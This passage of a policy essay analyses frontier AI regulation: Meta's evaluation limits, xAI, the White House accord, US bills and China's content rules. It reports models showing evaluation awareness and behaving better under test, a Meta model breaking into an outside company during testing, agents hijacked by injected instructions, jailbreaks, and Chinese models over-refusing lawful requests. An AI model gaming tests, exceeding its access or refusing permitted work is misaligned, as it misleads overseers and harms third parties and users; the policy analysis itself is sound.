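| Model | MASK (limit: at least 40%) | Agentic misalignment (limit: at most 50%) |
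|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 89.1 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 95.7 | 1.1 |

These limits are very lenient. All five models pass the honesty test, including one whose score is less than half the best. Muse Spark met the limit on agentic misalignment by 2.3 points, while two rivals showed none of the harmful behaviour. Meta published the limits the day before it launched the model, when it presumably knew most of the results, so it may have chosen a limit the model would pass. The timing does not prove this, but nobody outside the company can rule it out, and SB 53 would allow it.

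Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had observed in any model, which makes the narrow pass less reassuring. Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or Meta's decision to launch. In Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test. It did so more often in some alignment tests, where a small improvement in behaviour could turn a fail into a pass. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test produces the same kind of misleading result as Volkswagen's test-detecting software, even if no engineer intended it.

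Meta deserves credit for publishing this. It also concedes that a strategic enough model could make an entire evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. SB 53 does not require either point, so a company that only wanted a document with no admitted weaknesses could have left both out.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, gives the next model an agentic misalignment score of 1.1%, down from 47.7% for the earlier model. The limit cannot have forced this improvement, because the earlier model had already passed. Meta was about to offer the new model to outside developers as an agent, and they would not want one that acts against its user, so the result supports Zuckerberg's claim that customers pay for alignment. Publishing the earlier model's poor score beside two zeros may also have pushed Meta to improve. Alternatively, the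 new model may have become better at recognising the test. Its score on a separate test of how well a model understands its own situation rose from 29.3 to 55.1.

No publicly known loss-of-control result has changed a release. Meta found that Muse Spark posed a high risk for biological and chemical weapons, added safeguards and only then released it, as its framework requires. Every result in the loss-of-control section fell below the level at which Meta would have had to act.

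### The break-in during testing

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a cybersecurity test, but it did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside company running the test, which had accidentally given the model access to the internet.

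Muse Spark 1.1 had done poorly on harder hacking tests, solving 0.8% of the tasks on one benchmark and 0.5% on another, so its scores did not predict this. The victim may have had weak defences, as real companies often do. Meta had judged that the model might pose a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards, but it relied mainly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring users for persistent misuse. Those measures cannot stop a break-in when no malicious user is involved and the evaluators have asked the model to hack something.

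Better containment would have stopped it, but containment is one of the weakest parts of Meta's framework. The section on loss of control focuses on whether Meta can evaluate a model before release and monitor it afterwards. Meta put the "loss of ability to contain AI" in a separate part for emerging risks, which it considered too poorly understood to assess rigorously. Four months later, Meta had to disclose a containment failure. SB 53 had not required the framework to be more specific. The law requires developers to describe how they protect a model from theft and manage the risks of internal use, but it does not mention the environments where they or their contractors test models.

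Two days after the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A state official with a duty to review incidents could have raised the same concerns, but SB 53 gave the Office of Emergency Services no right to a report, because nobody was hurt and the model was not known to have deceived Meta.

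Meta says it would update a model's preparedness report if, for example, the model were involved in a major incident. SB 53 makes such a promise enforceable, which is an advantage of plan-and-disclose rules. But the attorney general would first have to show that the incident was "major", a word Meta did not define.

### xAI, whose founder does fear a catastrophe

If leaders' beliefs determined how carefully a company works, xAI should be far ahead of Meta. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%. He publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry opposed it. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice but refused the transparency and copyright chapters, calling requirements outside the safety rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". This choice fits a company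 that takes catastrophic risk seriously and dislikes other regulation.

xAI's record in 2025 was much less consistent. It published a draft framework in February, promised a final version within three months and missed the deadline. On 8 July its chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler. The next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a published safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. The final framework and a short model card for Grok 4 appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

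For loss of control, xAI's framework relied mainly on MASK, the same honesty test as Meta's. xAI would release a model if its dishonesty rate on the test was below 50%. By xAI's own figures, Grok 4's rate was 43%. The rate for Grok 4.1, released that November, was 49% when it reasoned before answering, which was higher but still under the limit.

Meta's example limit is even looser. A minimum honesty score of 40% allows a model to lie up to 60% of the time, assuming both companies calculate the score in the same way. But Muse Spark lied in only about 11% of cases, so Meta had the much more honest model even though its chief executive is the more skeptical of the two. Muse Spark is newer than either Grok model, which may explain part of the gap.

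The xAI limit is especially odd because Musk has long argued that the safest AI is one that cares above all about the truth, so his company should have been strictest about honesty. The shared choice of test is weak evidence of either leader's priorities, because Scale AI, Wang's former company, created MASK with the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI.

One explanation is that fear of a catastrophe and faith in safety testing are different beliefs. The cost model gave a worried leader a benefit of 50 from full compliance, more than the 45 needed to make it worthwhile. That benefit is really a product:

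value of avoiding a catastrophe × reduction in its probability from the firm's own work.

If leaders value avoiding the catastrophe at 1000 and think their own testing lowers its probability by five percentage points, the benefit of testing is 50 and they comply fully. If they expect the danger to come mostly from rivals, they may think their testing lowers the probability by only half a point. The benefit is then 5, and they behave almost exactly like leaders who do not believe in the danger. They might even decide that overtaking their rivals is safest, and then they would see every week of testing as reducing safety.

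Musk may reason in this way, though xAI's record has simpler explanations. It was a young company in a hurry, with less experience of safety work than its older rivals, and engineers cannot learn what to do on launch day from a founder's public warnings. Meta had long-established product review teams and had learned from years of regulatory trouble to document its decisions. Two companies are too few to measure the effect of belief, but they do show that a regulator should not excuse a developer from scrutiny because its founder is worried.

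SB 53 treats Meta's and xAI's limits the same way. The attorney general could act if xAI released a model that lied more than half the time while its framework still ruled that out. But xAI could raise the limit before the release if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

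## Washington's voluntary accord and the bills for approval before release

The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53 or to the AI Act's duties on frontier models. Since 29 September 2026 it has had the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

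The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, who had recently said he saw no need for the industry to coordinate a slowdown. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

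### What the six companies promised

The accord's four points centre on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It originally set no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

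Auditors have little to do at first, because a company must hire an auditor one month before it needs any standards to audit against. Its board committee may meet on the day those standards take effect, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so a developer that doubts the risk can write undemanding ones and pass its audit honestly.

The controls do address an important problem, though. The White House says they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access was behind the summer's break-ins, and Meta's own framework is weak on preventing it.

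*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The formal sanction S in the cost model is therefore zero, and the only penalty is embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, and its chairman helps lead the task force, so a company that announced an audit and never held one might run some legal risk. But the task force is also charged with preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*), and nobody in the administration has threatened to use the commission's powers this way.

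### Why Meta signed this and not the EU Code

| | White House accord | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Content | Four points on one page | Ten commitments, with detailed measures under each |
| Who chooses the outside checker | The company | The company, within the Code's rules on independence and skill |
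| Who reads the findings | The company's board | The AI Office |
| Sanction | None | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover |

Companies choose their own evaluators under both the accord and the Code, so in either case an evaluator that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The two differ more in who receives the results. Under the Code, the developer sends a report on each model to a regulator that can demand more documents. Zuckerberg told reporters that under the accord the companies' boards would review the auditors' reports. Because he controls Meta, its directors would depend on his willingness to listen if they wanted to delay a model against his wishes.

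The accord also costs Meta little money. Its board was already due to approve the safety criteria for releases, and Meta needed better containment anyway after one of its models broke into another company.

Fear of offending the president is a weaker explanation for Meta's decision to sign. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the same lunch and their companies did not sign, with no publicly known consequence. Meta had more to gain from signing. Its main rivals were calling for the industry to pace development, and Zuckerberg needed an answer to public alarm that did not involve slowing down. An accord about audits gave him one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Signing the EU Code would have hurt Meta politically, because the company would have endorsed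 a system of regulation that it was publicly attacking.

Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start". It goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes an outside audit, which the Californian law does not require. If Meta wrote the audit into the safety framework it publishes under that law, the state's attorney general could hold the company to it. Otherwise the promise depends on the signatories' goodwill. Two weeks before the accord, Senator Adam Schiff of California welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require them at every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

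### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
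| What the developer must do | Submit to evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| If the developer refuses or fails | Government may block the model | No approval, so no lawful release | Commerce Secretary may block the model |
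| Status | Bill by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat; not law | Bill by Schiff, a Democrat; not law | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act would change least for an unconvinced developer. The original version, which a bipartisan group introduced on 23 July, required risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under this kind of plan-and-disclose rule, an auditor can catch a developer that does not follow its plan, but without a federal standard the auditor has much less basis to object when a developer faithfully follows a thin one. The power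 to block a model helps, but a government that had set no standard in advance would have to justify each intervention from scratch.

The MONITOR Act would require prior approval, which changes the developer's calculation more. Let V be the profit that the developer expects from a model, and let r be the extra chance of rejection if it submits superficial evidence. Paper compliance now costs c + rV, so full compliance is cheaper when

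r > (C − c) / V.

With C = 100 and c = 5 as before, and V = 10,000, the developer does the real work once r exceeds 0.95%. Under the earlier sanction of 1,000, the chance of detection had to exceed 9.5%. A rejected developer can usually improve its evidence and try again, so suppose it loses only a quarter of the profit. The threshold then rises to 3.8%, still much lower than the 9.5% under the fine. The developer's opinion of the risk does not affect this calculation, because it loses the sales whether or not it believes the model is dangerous.

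But r depends on how able and willing the verifier is to reject superficial evidence. If developers can choose among competing verifiers, the lenient ones will attract business unless the government removes their accreditation.

The SAFE AI Act draft deals with this by having government staff test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. This would cover much of the period that the EU's AI Act may not. Evaluators who work inside the company could also see how its managers respond to a bad result, which submitted documents don't reliably show. In terms of the model, they raise q.

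The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Zuckerberg would find no other part of the three proposals harder to accept. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

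### Liability and the developer's own estimate

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so future victims would not have to argue that a model's acting autonomously is no defence. Existing law may already cover some of these cases. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs make that argument.

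Liability should work well against break-ins by AI agents. These have happened several times, and the victims can sue. Even a developer that considers extinction a fantasy can see that its agents have entered other companies' systems, so it has a financial reason to contain them better.

Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophe because the developer multiplies the damages by its own estimate of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A developer that puts the annual chance at one in a thousand expects to lose $1 billion a year, while one that puts it at one in a million expects to lose $1 million. Neither could pay the full amount, which is about five times Meta's annual revenue, so the incentive to prevent it is even smaller.

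The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give other obligations consequences. That may work for a developer who worries about such harms, but one who doubts the risk has little reason to fear liability, so regulation has to rely on someone else's estimate of the risk. Prior approval uses the government's estimate. Compulsory insurance could use insurers' estimates, if any were willing to price the risk.

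### The effort to override state laws

While these proposals took shape, much of the industry and the Trump administration were trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. To fit the Senate's budget rules, its supporters made compliance a condition of certain broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration then asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

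In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it could also have displaced several state laws on developers, including three on frontier models.

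The exchange was not obviously bad for safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. The definition might therefore have covered the break-ins that SB 53 did not require developers to report. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which SB 53 includes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

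The sponsors scaled back the plan to override state laws in stages. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. For an unconvinced developer, this removes the main attraction of a federal law, which was to replace several sets of duties with one.

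Developers that fear a catastrophe also lobby for milder rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that the bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a bill can require a lot of testing and still give the government little power to act on the results.

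### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed state-by-state regulation. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates for state office and had committed $65 million by February 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

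The $65 million is less than 0.1% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, but it is 65 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53, so fear of California's fines cannot explain it. It makes more sense as a precaution against stricter laws, especially any that could delay a model's release.

The industry's political spending seems to have achieved little in its first big test. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that AI had decided few races. Because the national swing was so large, this election is a poor measure of what the money can do, and the industry will probably try again. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis by Irwin which found that AI spending in the 2028 campaign will far exceed the midterm total. For the next two years, the larger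 obstacle to a strict law is Trump, whose veto can be overridden only by a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### The case against prior approval

Opponents of prior approval argue first that it causes delay. While a developer waits for permission, it loses sales and its customers go without a useful product. If the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, the people who defend computer systems have to wait for it too. Zuckerberg fears that America could lose its lead if releases are delayed by even a month, and on the day of the accord Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology.

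Yet developers already choose delays of this length themselves. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House lunch. Congress could also limit the delay by giving the regulator a deadline. A short delay is easiest to justify for models with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

In June the Trump administration ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, so it has not left releases entirely to the companies. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But by September the administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, and a coalition urged it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A developer that doubts the risk should prefer a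 statute to this arrangement, because it could then at least read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court. Secret criteria also make it easier for officials to favour a friendly company.

A second objection is that established companies will capture the system. Large developers can afford compliance departments, and a licence requirement keeps out competitors that cannot. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licensing would also create the fixed-cost problem that Mistral complained about in Europe.

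A high threshold partly addresses this objection. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, and a company that can afford to train a competing model can also afford to have it tested. The leading companies also do not appear to have been seeking licensing recently. Meta promoted a voluntary accord, and Anthropic circulated a bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Capture could still happen more slowly, because evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The SAFE AI Act draft would therefore work better if the government rotated evaluators between companies.

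The objection about expertise is the hardest to answer. Trump said of frontier models that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The Institute for Security and Technology, which is more sympathetic to regulation, similarly argues that an approval requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An agency without them could either delay models it doesn't understand or approve any model submitted with enough paperwork. Political pressure would push it towards approval, and r would fall close to zero.

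Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes could. Accountability for outcomes might work for break-ins, which happen often enough to reveal which verifiers are careless. It would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful verifiers would have the same record until it did. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are so few developers to assess.

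Even with better staff, the regulator would have to decide what developers must prove about a model. It could reasonably demand evidence that a test environment has no route to the internet, which engineers can check. But it has no comparable test for whether a capable model is hiding its aims. If the law put the burden of proof on developers, a strict regulator could refuse to approve any sufficiently capable model until such a test existed, which would amount to a pause in releases.

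## China's content rules for AI models

China has required something close to prior approval for public AI services since August 2023, while prior approval is only a proposal in the United States. The Chinese rules mainly concern the output that models give users, and much of their purpose is political. They are also the clearest case of binding rules changing how developers train their models, and they don't require developers to share the government's aims.

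### The 2023 measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability (Pan and Xu, 2026). In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu see these rules as an extension of China's internet censorship, in which companies remove forbidden content themselves and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can fine them or shut them down if they do not.

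Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Before releasing such a service, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. By November 2025, providers had done so for 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The official term for this step is "filing", but Pan and Xu describe it as government approval.

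### The test and its pass marks

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out how to pass the assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes this document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took over the document's main numbers in November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company makes the Qwen models, helped to draft the national standard.

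Both documents list 31 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist values, a heading that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen concern commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. CSET translated a companion draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and points out that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

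A developer builds three banks of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

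When 300 questions of each kind are sampled, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and at most 15 of the permitted ones. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. It also cannot pass by making the model refuse all questions about China, because the permitted questions must cover the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

The 90% pass mark applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", so a developer has to change the model to reach it and cannot just filter out bad answers before users see them. The 2025 standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that human annotators have labelled for safety, and using risky test questions to improve the model. It also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and requires at least 96% of 4,000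 hand-checked training items to be acceptable.

The catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity technology* lists GB/T 45654-2025 as a "recommended" standard, so it does not bind developers by itself. But the measures are binding, and a developer that ignored the standard would have to convince the regulator some other way that it complies with them. The 2024 document allows this if the developer can prove that its own method is equally effective. In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese developers release new models. This is a bigger concern for records of where training data came from than for a model's answers, which anyone can check.

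### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

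The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of the gap on sensitive ones. The version of ChatGLM in the study had a low refusal rate, which could be because it came out before the measures took effect or because the model has academic origins. Pan and Xu therefore do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

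Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only whether the request was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

| Share of requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
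|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause. Political organising is riskier in China, and a cautious model might refuse for that reason. But the increase was much larger in the Chinese models. Even when the opinion was pro-government, they refused 24% of requests to express it and 54% of requests to organise others behind it. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censorship also suppresses collective action more consistently than criticism.

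Neither study can isolate the effect of regulation, because Chinese models also differ in their training data. But the standard instructs developers to train for these results, and the regulator has described companies doing so. In its account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of sensitive content. Regulation is therefore the most likely main cause.

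### Trained behaviour and added filters

A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse or to give approved answers, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Or it can add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers.

Chinese services use both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the developer Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts to its Kimi K3 model in this way. The benchmark also found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, even though such claims appear in mainstream Western reporting.

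The difference between a filter and trained behaviour matters when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads them and runs the model abroad leaves the filter behind but keeps the trained behaviour. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers even when it ran outside DeepSeek's service. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and other models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The prompts were spread unevenly across subjects, so to compare subjects fairly the researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

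Studies of the models themselves also provide some evidence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to agreement with Chinese government positions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1 and Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English on a small benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty, and that R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately.

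How much of this foreign users notice depends partly on the language they use. In December 2025 CAISI reported that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. But Liu and colleagues found that the extra refusals for requests about China were more common in English, while in Chinese the models' answers more often avoided the request without openly refusing.

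A foreign company that builds a product on Chinese weights may therefore pass on political restrictions without knowing it. It can also remove them. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and Naseh and colleagues found none of the censorship they looked for in the retrained version. Likewise, if a rule required developers to train open models for alignment, every copy would have the trained behaviour, but anyone willing to pay for retraining could remove it.

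DeepSeek's other releases suggest that censorship does not automatically pass from one model to another. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs censored at most 0.3%, probably because those outputs contained few political questions.

### Why the rule works on an indifferent developer

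Under the cost model, a developer need not care about socialist values to comply. The threshold for r, the extra chance of rejection for superficial work, is again (C − c)/V, where V is the profit from releasing the service in China. V is large for a developer that depends on the Chinese market.

The extra cost of real compliance, C − c, is small. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it scored about as well in maths and science as it did without the added answers. Covering every forbidden subject takes more work, but the experiment suggests that a developer can comply without losing much capability.

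The chance of rejection, r, can be high because officials can run the test themselves. The 2024 document lets developers assess their own models, and a dishonest developer could fill its question bank with easy questions. But Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models for appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 20% of such questions, and an official asks it 100 and allows at most 10 failures. The chance that it passes is

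P(at most 10 failures in 100, at 20% each) ≈ 0.6%.

The official needs no access to the weights and little technical knowledge, because whatever the government objects to is in the text of the answer. For the same reason, it is hard for a developer to pass an audit without complying in practice. If it trains its model to give approved answers solely to pass, users will usually get approved answers too.

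The rule still has gaps where officials check less. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for new wordings of requests that the Chinese models had refused in English. In preliminary results from a separate set of prompts, the search got the models to comply in 74.5% of cases. The models also refuse too much, turning down 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. A developer risks punishment for a forbidden answer, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user. The 5% limit on such refusals does little to correct this because it applies to questions the developer writes.

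Complying with China's content rules also did not make DeepSeek careful about safety in general. NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, tested R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A rival government ran the tests, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason. DeepSeek evidently put much less effort into these problems than into political questions.

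### Why the method does not transfer directly to misalignment

When a model gives an approved answer about Taiwan, an official can see that it has done what the government wants. A good answer to a question about deception is much weaker evidence of alignment, because a model hiding its aims could give the same answer as an honest one. The evaluator needs to know how the model would behave elsewhere, including when it thinks nobody is checking. This is harder to infer if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, as Meta's Muse Spark did at a record rate.

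Rare failures are another problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 tasks reveals it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 1%.

If the model performs ten million tasks a day after release, it will fail about 100 of them. The Chinese test allows one answer in ten to be bad, which may be tolerable for offensive text but not for agents that break into other companies. A regulator could require a lower failure rate and many more test tasks. That would help catch rare failures, but not a model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout.

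In the cost model, r then becomes small for an unusual reason. Even a competent, determined regulator may be unable to tell real alignment work from training that only improves test scores. An indifferent developer would choose whichever is cheaper.

Some alignment work does fit the Chinese method. For example, a regulator could hide malicious instructions in a web page and count how often an agent follows them. Officials can easily tell whether the agent followed the instructions, and they can repeat the test with examples the developer has not seen. A pass mark on such a test would probably have forced DeepSeek to improve on the hijacking results that NIST reported.

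### What the Chinese standards require on loss of control

The 2024 document from TC260 briefly addresses loss of control. It tells providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to "exercise caution" toward AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But this instruction is in chapter 4, and the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a developer can pass without testing for any of these abilities or reporting on them.

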